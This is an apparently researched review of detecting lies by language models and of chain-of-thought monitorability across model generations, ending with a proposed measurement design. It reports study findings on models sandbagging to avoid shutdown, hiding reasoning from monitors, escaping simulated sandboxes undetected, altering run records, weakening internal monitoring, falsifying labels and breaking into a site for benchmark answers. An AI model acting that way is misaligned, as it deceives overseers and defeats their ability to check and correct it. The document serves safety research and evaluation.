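Unlike a probe, a language model can act as a lie detector without labelled lies or access to another model's activations, because anyone can show it a conversation and ask whether the assistant lied. If models get better at answering that question as they become more capable, each new generation of models that could lie will also provide a better lie detector.

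### Asking a model about its own lies

Hopkins and colleagues tested this on lies that open models had produced themselves. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They usually identified possible lies as MASK does, by comparing a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure. GPT-5 reviewed these cases with full information about the task.

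In one setting, a model playing chess is warned that a rating above 1200 means permanent shutdown. It picks a weaker move and sticks to it when asked to reconsider. In another setting, examples in the prompt teach the model that starred answers are correct. The model then chooses a wrong answer because it has a star, and justifies it plausibly without mentioning the star.

In the first test, models had to spot lies without any extra training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models scored near chance.

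The larger model scored much higher as a judge, but the models were judging their own lies. As with games among copies, a high score could mean that Qwen3-235B judges well or that its lies are easy to spot. Some were certainly easy, because the system prompt in the debate settings told the model to lie, so a judge that could read the prompt had little left to detect.

Models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character, and that the third-person question takes it out of the role. But the third-person prompt also let the model explain itself and give a score from 1 to 100, while the simplest self-report prompt required a one-letter answer. The extra reasoning and finer scale may account for some of the advantage.

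EleutherAI also got very good results by asking Qwen 3.5 27B to judge its own conversations as if another model had written them, but the approach didn't carry over to Gemma or Nemotron.

Self-reports of sandbagging were unreliable partly because honest models sometimes confessed to it. Cooney and colleagues also asked ordinary models about four other hidden behaviours, such as fabricating citations, that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B did so on 0% to 2.5%. This lower false-positive rate doesn't show that the newer models would admit to behaviours they did have.

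### Training on some kinds of lie and testing on others

Gemma's scores were middling, so Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma models further to answer the question with a single letter. They used half the kinds of lie for training and kept the other half for testing. On familiar kinds, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting without training. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of data closed the gap between familiar and new kinds.

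The trained detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like. A detector trained on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can succeed by recognizing agreement, and it worked fairly well on other forms of sycophancy. Sandbagging, where models feign weakness, was the hardest to catch with detectors trained on other lies. The exception was a detector trained on models that denied an ability involving ASCII characters. It also worked on the chess setting, which is another case of sandbagging.

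The researchers offer three possible explanations:

- **The model can't see why it answered as it did.** A star may determine the answer while a separate process writes the explanation. The model would then be inventing a reason without concealing anything, and training can't teach it to report a cause it has no access to. Judging a transcript in the third person doesn't require that access.
- **Some of the lies are reflexes.** A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because of how the user phrased the question, with no aim of misleading anyone.
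- **The context changes what the model believes.** A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in that role. A detector trained on such cases learns to spot the change of context.

If reflexes or changed beliefs are the explanation, part of the problem is that the training examples weren't lies, so a better detector wouldn't solve it.

### Liars' Bench and its successors

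Earlier detectors had also failed on unfamiliar lies. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes lies that models told for different reasons. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes four kinds. A model may lie because it was instructed to deceive, deny knowing the answer to a harmful question, choose a wrong answer to such a question, or claim the opposite of its established description of itself.

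Cooney and colleagues report that linear probes did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings. They report the same of detectors that ask the suspected liar a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions and look for a pattern in how strongly it favours each answer.

In a follow-up, Cooney and colleagues compared these detectors with GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's answer and chain of thought but not the system prompt. On models trained to lie, GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Median balanced accuracy was 0.65 for their "did you lie?" probe, 0.52 for the older probe and 0.50 for the unrelated questions, although all three had medians above 0.80 when models were prompted to lie. The test favoured GPT-5.5 Pro because the researchers had kept only cases where the tested model's hidden belief was visible in its chain of thought.

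They also used GPT-5.5 Pro to judge prompted lies from every model in their main comparison. This tests a fixed detector against increasingly capable models, and the table gives its results for some of them.

| Model that lied | Writes out reasoning | Judge's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.85 |
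| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 0.98 |

A frozen judge did better on the more capable models, largely because they wrote down what they were doing in their reasoning. If these models had been getting better at hiding lies, the judge should have done worse. When a model's reasoning didn't reveal a lie, a wrong trivia answer could be an honest mistake, and the judge flagged a reply only when its confidence was at least 8 out of 10. Nobody had told the models to keep signs of lying out of their reasoning, so the result doesn't show how the judge would do against a model that tried to.

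A better procedure can also improve a judge without changing the model. In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest that used the Liars' Bench definition of lying, teams could use Qwen 3.5 9B to judge models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organizers' basic judge had an AUROC of at least 0.949 for all three model families on one of the two validation sets, but only 0.526 to 0.611 on the other.

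EleutherAI split the judge's task into steps. The judge first answered the question without seeing the suspected model's reply, then rewrote that reply as a list of factual claims. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest, with the order of the two options reversed the second time. AUROC on the harder set rose to between 0.859 and 0.923. Adding information from inside the suspected model raised the average over both sets only from 0.926 to 0.945. A study that gives every judge the same simple prompt may therefore greatly underestimate what the judges can do.

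### What the judge already knows

A judge model that answers the question itself is partly checking facts. Even when there are no facts to check, its own knowledge can help it guess what another model knows.

EleutherAI showed this with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. Every question was paired with the same apology for not knowing the answer, so the wording could not reveal that the apology was false for the first group and true for the second. Three judges from different model families still had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking only whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer each question correctly gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

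This works because models train on much of the same text and tend to know the same things. It should work less well when the suspect knows more than the judge, for instance about research it has just done. A judge from the suspect's own generation would probably remain more effective than an older one.

Detectors can also pick up irrelevant clues. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained a classifier on numerical representations of text to detect sandbagging. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize which model was writing. They also found that a language model acting as a monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, which would penalize honest models that make mistakes.

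### When is a false statement a lie?

All these scores depend on which replies were labeled as lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve an outcome.

One difficulty is telling deliberate deception from habit. The paper discusses a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalized for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which fooled a monitor. It may have planned to hide its bias, or picked up a habit of harsher wording without knowing why. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, for example by changing what the model believes its reader knows.

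Role-play is harder still. In one MASK scenario, the model is a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured him that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the reply reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer models generally rated most of the prompts unconvincing. So even if a benchmark's prompts and scoring rules stay the same, a growing share of the "lies" it records can be role-play.

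A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim. In MASK's roles, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Gemini may therefore not have been lying when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

A reply can be labelled a lie even if it also states the truth. EleutherAI cites a Liars' Bench example in which the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says the city is in Luxembourg.

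The definition of a lie can determine whether a detector scores above or below chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character who believes the reply. By that rule, the "did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 0.33 on Llama 3.3 70B when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt. If a lie were instead a reply that contradicts the character's beliefs, every label would flip and the same probe would score 0.67.

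Labellers who count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false don't have to establish the model's motive, but they still have to establish its belief. The chain of thought sometimes reveals the belief, but labels based on this reasoning miss lies that the model never writes about. Training a model to hold a belief doesn't guarantee that it will. Cooney and colleagues tested models trained to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. One test asked for a French translation in which the word endings depend on the speaker's gender. An earlier model trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one 23% of the time. Their own versions built on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

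Some labels are wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. In one Liars' Bench setting, models choose wrong answers to harmful questions taken from an existing test. Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of that test may be mislabelled. For Llama 3.3 70B, their automated check conflicted with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels.

### How wrong labels hide or create a trend

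In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, about 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it is presented as the model's own, 46% changed.

The effect of such errors on AUROC is easy to calculate if they are random. Let A be the detector's true AUROC, a the share of "lie" labels that are wrong, and b the share of "honest" labels that are wrong. AUROC compares one case from each group. If both labels are right, the detector ranks the pair correctly with probability A. If both are wrong, the probability is 1 − A. If only one is wrong, both cases are really of the same kind, and the ranking is a coin toss. Together, these give

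measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (1 − a − b).

The table applies this to an older and a newer generation of models, with the same error rate in both groups of labels.

| True AUROC, older → newer | Wrong labels in each group, older → newer | Measured AUROC, older → newer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.98 | 25% → 25% | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| 0.90 → 0.90 | 25% → 10% | 0.70 → 0.82 |
| 0.90 → 0.98 | 10% → 25% | 0.82 → 0.74 |

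In the first row, a constant error rate makes a real improvement look half as large. In the second, better labels make detection appear to improve when it hasn't. In the third, detection improves but appears to get worse, which could happen if newer models treated more of the test as fiction.

Labeling errors that aren't random can raise a score instead. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5's labels on 53 of 65 examples, or about 82%. If GPT-5 were wrong about the other 18% at random, in both groups, even a perfect detector would score only about 0.82. Qwen3-235B could then reach its 0.98 to 0.99 only by making many of the same mistakes. The human may have been wrong, and 65 examples is a small sample, but some of the apparent gain from larger judges could come from their sharing more of GPT-5's mistakes.

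Research on human lies also shows errors in both directions. Loconte and colleagues found that classifiers scored 5.7 percentage points higher when researchers had only told people whether to lie than when researchers could verify each statement. Classifiers scored 5.2 points lower than with verified statements when researchers had inferred the truth from plausible evidence such as court decisions.

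It is also unclear whether larger models appear to lie more often. In the August 2026 study, the lie rate was 23.8% for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 20.1% for the 235-billion-parameter one. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the rate rose with size, from 25.6% at 20 billion parameters to 41.7% at 120 billion. The kind of lie mattered more than model size. Sandbagging rates were above 76% for every model, while rates in the sycophancy settings stayed below about 32%.

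The 3.7-point fall in the Qwen family is smaller than the change a new judge prompt can produce. When Hollinsworth and colleagues replaced the judge's two-way choice between truthful and deceptive with a three-way choice, one model's measured deception rate rose from 23.5% to 30.0%. The judge's labels also matched human labels more closely, mainly because the new prompt caught partial omissions.

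Both prompts gave deception rates of around 80% for the smallest models and below 20% for the largest. That difference is far too big to come from the prompt wording alone. But the smallest models tended to invent details that weren't in the conversation, so part of the drop may be a decline in hallucination rather than in lying.

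## Whether successive frontier models are harder to monitor

GPT-5.5 Pro was better at judging lies told by newer open models than by older ones, largely because the newer models wrote down what they were doing. Companies also rely on models doing this when they use one model to supervise another. If models write down less, their lies may get harder to catch even as monitors improve. The only evidence on detection across successive frontier models comes from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, which have tested those models for this problem.

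### What a monitor gains from written reasoning

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions can usually recognize blatant harm, such as a deleted database. Subtler misconduct, such as sandbagging, is hard to tell from honest failure by actions alone, but the chain of thought may reveal it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Irving and colleagues, 2025) called the chance to read a model's reasoning in human language a unique opportunity for AI safety.

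Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* describes an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online AI library, to get the answers to a benchmark test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the model but wasn't running at the time.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on whether the model needs it to solve the problem. Most people can multiply 6 by 7 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Similarly, a model that can't solve a problem in one step has to write out its working, which a monitor can read, while a model that can solve it without writing may leave the monitor nothing to read.

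Many lies are easy in this sense. In one of OpenAI's tests, the agent's tools were broken, and it could deceive the user just by saying that it had finished the job. This was the only test of misconduct where the researchers found lies that the monitor had missed for lack of evidence. In the others, the few misses they found seemed to come from wrong labels.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning, the text may not be informative to a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures in such models, though it tested only harmless behaviour and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

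### OpenAI's measurements in 2025

OpenAI published the results of those tests in late 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. An agent does a task, a monitor answers a question about what it did, and the researchers compare the answer with the truth. They score the result as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate,

where the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor passes. A monitor that catches 90% of misconduct and passes 95% of innocent cases scores 0.855. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

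Unlike the F1 score that Panfilov and colleagues used, this score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. If both rates are 99%, F1 is 0.99 when half of the cases are misconduct but only 0.66 when 1% are. Comparing generations by F1 would therefore make a better-behaved new model look harder to monitor, even if the monitor judged each case just as well.

The tests come in three kinds. In the first, the coding task is impossible, so an agent that passes the checks must have cheated. In the second, each problem can only be solved with one of a few known theorems, and the monitor has to find evidence of one of them in the reasoning. In the third, something in the prompt is changed, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer.

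The third kind is the hardest to score, because nobody can see which answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks option D in 25% of cases without a hint and 85% with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets a perfect score. But if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, the hint caused 94% of the D answers, so the score can overstate how much of the hint's influence the monitor caught.

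GPT-5 Thinking served as the monitor in most of the experiments. Its scores generally rose as the agents' reasoning got longer.

Monitorability did not decline with release date. Of OpenAI's four models, o3-mini was the oldest and offered the best combination of monitorability and length of reasoning on the tests without tools. GPT-5, the newest, came second, ahead of o3 and o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst of the seven models in that comparison, but only OpenAI models acted as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's own agents.

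Model size did affect monitorability. Switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer makes the reasoning more readable but slightly reduces ability. OpenAI calls this loss a "monitorability tax".

The researchers also looked at reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason. This training could make reasoning harder to read, for example by rewarding models for keeping it short. In training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose at first and then mostly stayed level, though it dipped considerably midway through the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. OpenAI concluded that the trends so far were not particularly worrying, but cautioned that two runs were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

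### The Institute's findings in 2026

AISI was less optimistic in its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened. According to Taylor's summary, this could happen in more than twenty ways. The summary calls the chain of thought the most informative signal for monitoring, and describes watching actions alone as a minimum that isn't sufficient.

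That was a forecast, but on 2 December 2026 AISI published measurements from its tests of unreleased models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

The first concerns mathematics problems that a model must answer without writing out any working. AISI rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6 minutes.

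AISI's earlier estimate was lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives AISI's figures as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned then that Astra's result might be inflated because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

A separate test on a wider range of tasks also found a large jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did so well that the tasks could barely measure its limit. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their forecast was years too slow, but one exceptional model isn't enough to establish a new rate of progress.

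AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

The third experiment came closest to measuring detection itself. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, was easier to catch than Mythos 5.2, with 32% of its attempts succeeding undetected.

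The 45% comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. It excludes the runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

### What OpenAI and Google report

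The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. OpenAI's system card describes a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using the 2025 tests and some additions. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative, and sometimes empty. A monitor that read only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of that improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but on another test the monitor did better only because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. A monitor that read everything generally did worse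 on Astra than on Sol.

The next table gives results from OpenAI and AISI in the same system card. The first two rows show how often models followed instructions about what their reasoning should contain or look like. The last row shows how often a monitor reading only the reasoning caught models that researchers had told to sandbag and hide it.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
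|---|---|---|---|
| Control over reasoning, OpenAI's test (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control over reasoning, AISI's test | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Hidden sandbagging caught on a test of dangerous knowledge | Not given | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's design don't explain its greater control. But that control grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and rose along with the model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that greater capability is the whole explanation, because the drop is much larger than past trends would predict.

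If capability alone has made recent models harder to monitor, the next ones will probably be harder still, whereas if a training or design choice is responsible, developers could reverse it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios. Tomek Korbak, also of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

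### Told to hide, or hiding unasked

Most of these results measure what models can do when researchers tell them to. AISI's tests of control over reasoning, for example, do not measure how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In one OpenAI experiment that falls between the two, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when the researchers said nothing about monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when they mentioned that such a monitor was present, although they had not asked Astra to evade it. This is some evidence of a propensity to conceal attacks, but it is not evidence of a propensity to attack, since the researchers told Astra to do that. Mentioning the monitor made little difference in the sandbagging test on dangerous knowledge, where detection fell only after an explicit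 instruction to hide.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents, acting on their own, had tried to alter records of their runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with its reasoning.

OpenAI argues that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. But monitors, like the auditor in *LH-Deception*, can flag only what they detect, so poorer detection may explain part of the drop. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because detection suffers less from uninformative reasoning when monitors also read actions.

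Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, counted false entries in a data-labelling task instead. Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36% of 100 runs. Apollo warned against relying on this drop because Astra often showed signs of suspecting a test. These suspicions appeared in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting.

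In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. Suspecting a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, but where it does, low rates of misconduct in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Measured rates of test awareness also depend on what models write down, so a future model that stopped mentioning tests would seem less aware of them even if it was just as aware.

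### Better at escaping, or better at hiding

The sandbox result, like the code game in Engels and colleagues' study, combines two skills, because an attempt counts only if the model escapes and the monitor misses it. If the monitor misses 70% of each model's escapes, a model that escapes in 20% of its attempts scores 14%, and one that escapes in 64% scores about 45% without being any better at hiding.

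The same scores could come from better hiding alone. If both models escape in half of their attempts, the score rises from 14% to 45% when the share of escapes that the monitor misses rises from 28% to 90%. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how often each model escaped, whether or not the monitor noticed, and the headline figures don't include that. They do show that Mythos 5.2 escaped in at least 45% of the attempts it carried out, so if earlier models escaped less often, some of the increase must have come from skill at the task.

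Either way, more escapes go unnoticed, which is what matters to someone relying on that sandbox and monitor. But a developer could respond to the first case with a stronger sandbox, while the second calls for a better monitor. Refusals complicate the comparison further, because two models may refuse different kinds of attempt, and their results would then cover different sets of attempts.

### Was the monitor upgraded?

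OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor in most of its 2025 experiments and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its main comparison of Sol with Astra. That comparison used the same monitor for both models, so it is a good test of whether Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It can't show whether detection has fallen behind, because the monitor was a generation older than Astra. Testing that would require a monitor as new as Astra, with access to the same reasoning and actions.

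凤凰网 doesn't identify the monitor used in the sandbox experiment or say whether AISI used the same one throughout. If AISI used the same monitor, the rise from below 15% to 45% shows a fixed monitor becoming less effective, which happens whenever agents improve. If AISI used newer monitors for later models, the result is more worrying, because detection got worse despite the upgrade.

METR's January 2026 study, *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, used a more informative design. It reports the share of completed side tasks that went uncaught for many pairs of agents and monitors, and labels each reasoning agent by whether the monitor could see its reasoning. Readers can therefore compare the effects of changing the agent, the monitor or the access to reasoning separately. The comparisons have a gap, though, because OpenAI asked METR to use only OpenAI monitors on transcripts in which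 GPT-5's reasoning was visible.

Better monitors will help only if there is evidence for them to find. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives the example of an agent that reasons in French and a monitor that can't read it. A monitor that reads French would solve that problem, but no monitor can read reasoning that the agent never wrote. The study also found that giving a weak monitor more computing time helped it more when it could see the agent's reasoning. Less informative reasoning may therefore hurt detection both by removing evidence and by reducing the benefit of a more powerful monitor.

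Sandbagging shows how severe this limit can be. OpenAI removed the instruction to sandbag from the record and gave the rest to the first layer of its production monitoring system. On the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, that layer caught almost none of the sandbagging by Sol or Astra, even without an instruction to hide it, so detection on this test was already poor before Astra. On a software test, the layer caught fewer than half of Astra's sandbagging cases without an instruction to hide and 2.1% with one.

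Monitoring works much better when misconduct requires visible actions or long reasoning. In the decoy experiment, a monitor that read both reasoning and actions caught all of Astra's successful attacks. When researchers told Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems, a sensitive monitor with the full record caught almost all of the sabotage, though the production system sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alarm. Researchers also gave Astra secret mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but the monitor detected it every time.

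AISI likewise still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Developers could try to reverse them. OpenAI improved monitorability in many of its 2025 tests by asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models explicitly to produce readable reasoning. OpenAI is also investigating probes and training methods that encourage monitorability, but says there is real uncertainty about whether these efforts will be enough as models become more capable.

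## A measurement that would settle the question

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a monitor from the previous generation, and AISI's sandbox figures combine skill at escaping with skill at hiding. To find out whether deception is improving faster than detection, researchers would have to test several generations of deceivers against several generations of detectors on the same tasks, and measure the results in the same unit.

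### Tasks with a record of the truth

The study needs tasks where researchers know which statements are deceptive without relying on a detector. The best candidates are tasks in which an agent does something and then reports on it. Smith and colleagues note that when a chatbot contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement it believes, whereas an agent's actions can expose a false report. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and, in half the runs, also has a hidden goal, such as copying a file. The log shows whether it copied the file. If the agent copied the file and then denies doing so, the denial is false and the agent had reason to know that.

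We can't tell from the log whether the agent took the situation seriously. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write MASK's prompts, it very often answered "AI safety researcher", which it seldom did for prompts from real users. The study could ask every generation of models the same question about its tasks, and remove a task for all of them if any generation gives that answer. Otherwise, role-play might account for more of the newest models' apparent lies than the oldest models'.

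Researchers also need to distinguish strategic lies from habitual ones. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines to be let out when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets it let out. Researchers can run a similar test on an agent by telling it that its supervisor has already read the log. An agent that lies to influence the supervisor should usually stop, since the lie can no longer work.

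### Deceivers, detectors and their budgets

Three generations are too few to establish a trend. The slope of a line fitted to three points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it is at least 12.7 times its standard error. The multiple falls to 4.3 with four points and 3.2 with five. The models should also come from several companies, because successive models from one company share much of their training.

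The models being tested have to deceive as well as they can. If some refuse or hold back, the results reflect propensity as well as capability, as they did for GPT-5.2 in the conspiracy experiments. Prompting alone may not get a model's best attempt, so researchers would need to test versions of each model without its usual safeguards, in a contained environment, and put equal effort into bringing out each model's ability. They could publish the detection rates without the tactics.

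Every deceiver should then face every detector, as in the games that Engels and colleagues used for their Elo ratings. Whichever side adapts last has an advantage, so a deceiver will look stronger if it can practise against the finished detector than if the detector's builders can train on its lies. Either side can adapt last, as long as it is the same side in every generation.

The frozen detector should be a monitor, since a probe fitted to one model won't work on the next. Its weights should be public so that researchers can store an exact copy instead of relying on a company to keep an old model available. The updated detector can be whatever combination of probes and monitors works best at the time, within fixed limits on computing time per case, labelled examples and staff hours. Without those limits, detection could appear to keep pace only because people were using more resources.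 Researchers should report results separately for detectors that can see a model's reasoning or activations and those that can't.

### A common unit

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, provides a suitable unit. Suppose again that a detector's scores for honest and deceptive replies form two bell curves of the same width. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, gives the usual formula. For a lie detector, it is

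d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1%) is −2.33. A detector that catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.33 = 3.17. Guessing gives a d′ of 0.

Loosening the detector's threshold doesn't change d′. The same detector could catch 97% of lies by flagging 10% of honest replies, and its d′ would still be 3.17. A detector therefore can't score better just by flagging more replies.

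The unit also works for people. The participants in Bond and DePaulo's review, who identified 47% of lies and mistook 39% of truths for lies, had a d′ of about 0.2. If a study reports only an AUROC, the conversion is

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC),

which *Represented but misread* (2026) uses to measure how well language models recognize AI-written text. An AUROC of 0.95 becomes 2.33, and one of 0.99 becomes 3.29.

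Converting published results to d′ still can't replace a new study, because any mistake in the published rates makes d′ wrong too. The deception probe from early 2025 had a d′ of 4.08 by its published figures, but 2.95 when Cooney and colleagues set the threshold correctly.

Real scores may not form two curves of equal width. If scores vary more for deceptive replies than for honest ones, d′ depends on the threshold. Suppose the centres are 3 apart, in units of the honest curve's standard deviation, and the deceptive curve is 1.5 times as wide. Then d′ would be 2.78 at a false positive rate of 1% and 2.43 at 10%. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative measure that allows for unequal widths, and notes that AUROC requires no assumption about the curves' shape. The simplest precaution is to use the same false positive rate throughout and publish the whole ROC curve, which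 plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

### A worked example

The following invented results cover three generations, with every detector set to flag 1% of honest replies.

| Deceiver's generation | Lies caught by frozen detector | Frozen d′ | Lies caught by updated detector | Updated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3.17 | 80% | 3.17 |
| 2 | 70% | 2.85 | 84% | 3.32 |
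| 3 | 60% | 2.58 | 87% | 3.45 |

Improvements in the deceivers lowered the frozen detector's d′ from 3.17 to 2.58, a drop of 0.59. Replacing the frozen detector with the newest one raised d′ against the third-generation deceiver from 2.58 to 3.45, a gain of 0.87. Detection therefore improved by 0.28 more than deception did.

Those two gains depend on the opponents used to measure them. Suppose the newest detector catches 95% of the oldest deceiver's lies, for a d′ of 3.97. Detection has then improved by 0.80 against the oldest deceiver, and deception has improved by 0.52 against the newest detector. Detection's gain is still larger by 0.28, but testing every detector against every deceiver would show whether the separate gains are stable or come from an unusual match between two particular models.

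### How many lies the study needs

With 500 deceptive cases per generation, the fall from 80% to 70% in the example is about 3.7 standard errors, so it would be easy to detect. The updated detector's rise from 80% to 84% is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a real rise of that size at the 5% level, the number of deceptive cases needed in each generation is

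n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. With 0.80 and 0.84, this comes to about 1,450. Many of the existing experiments are much smaller. Engels and colleagues ran 50 Wargames for each pair of models, which gives a single pair's win rate a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

The study needs even more honest cases. With only 500, a 1% false positive rate means five false alarms. The uncertainty in that count alone gives d′ a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the rise from 3.17 to 3.32. With 10,000 honest cases, this part of the error falls to about 0.04. Honest cases should be much easier to collect than good lies.

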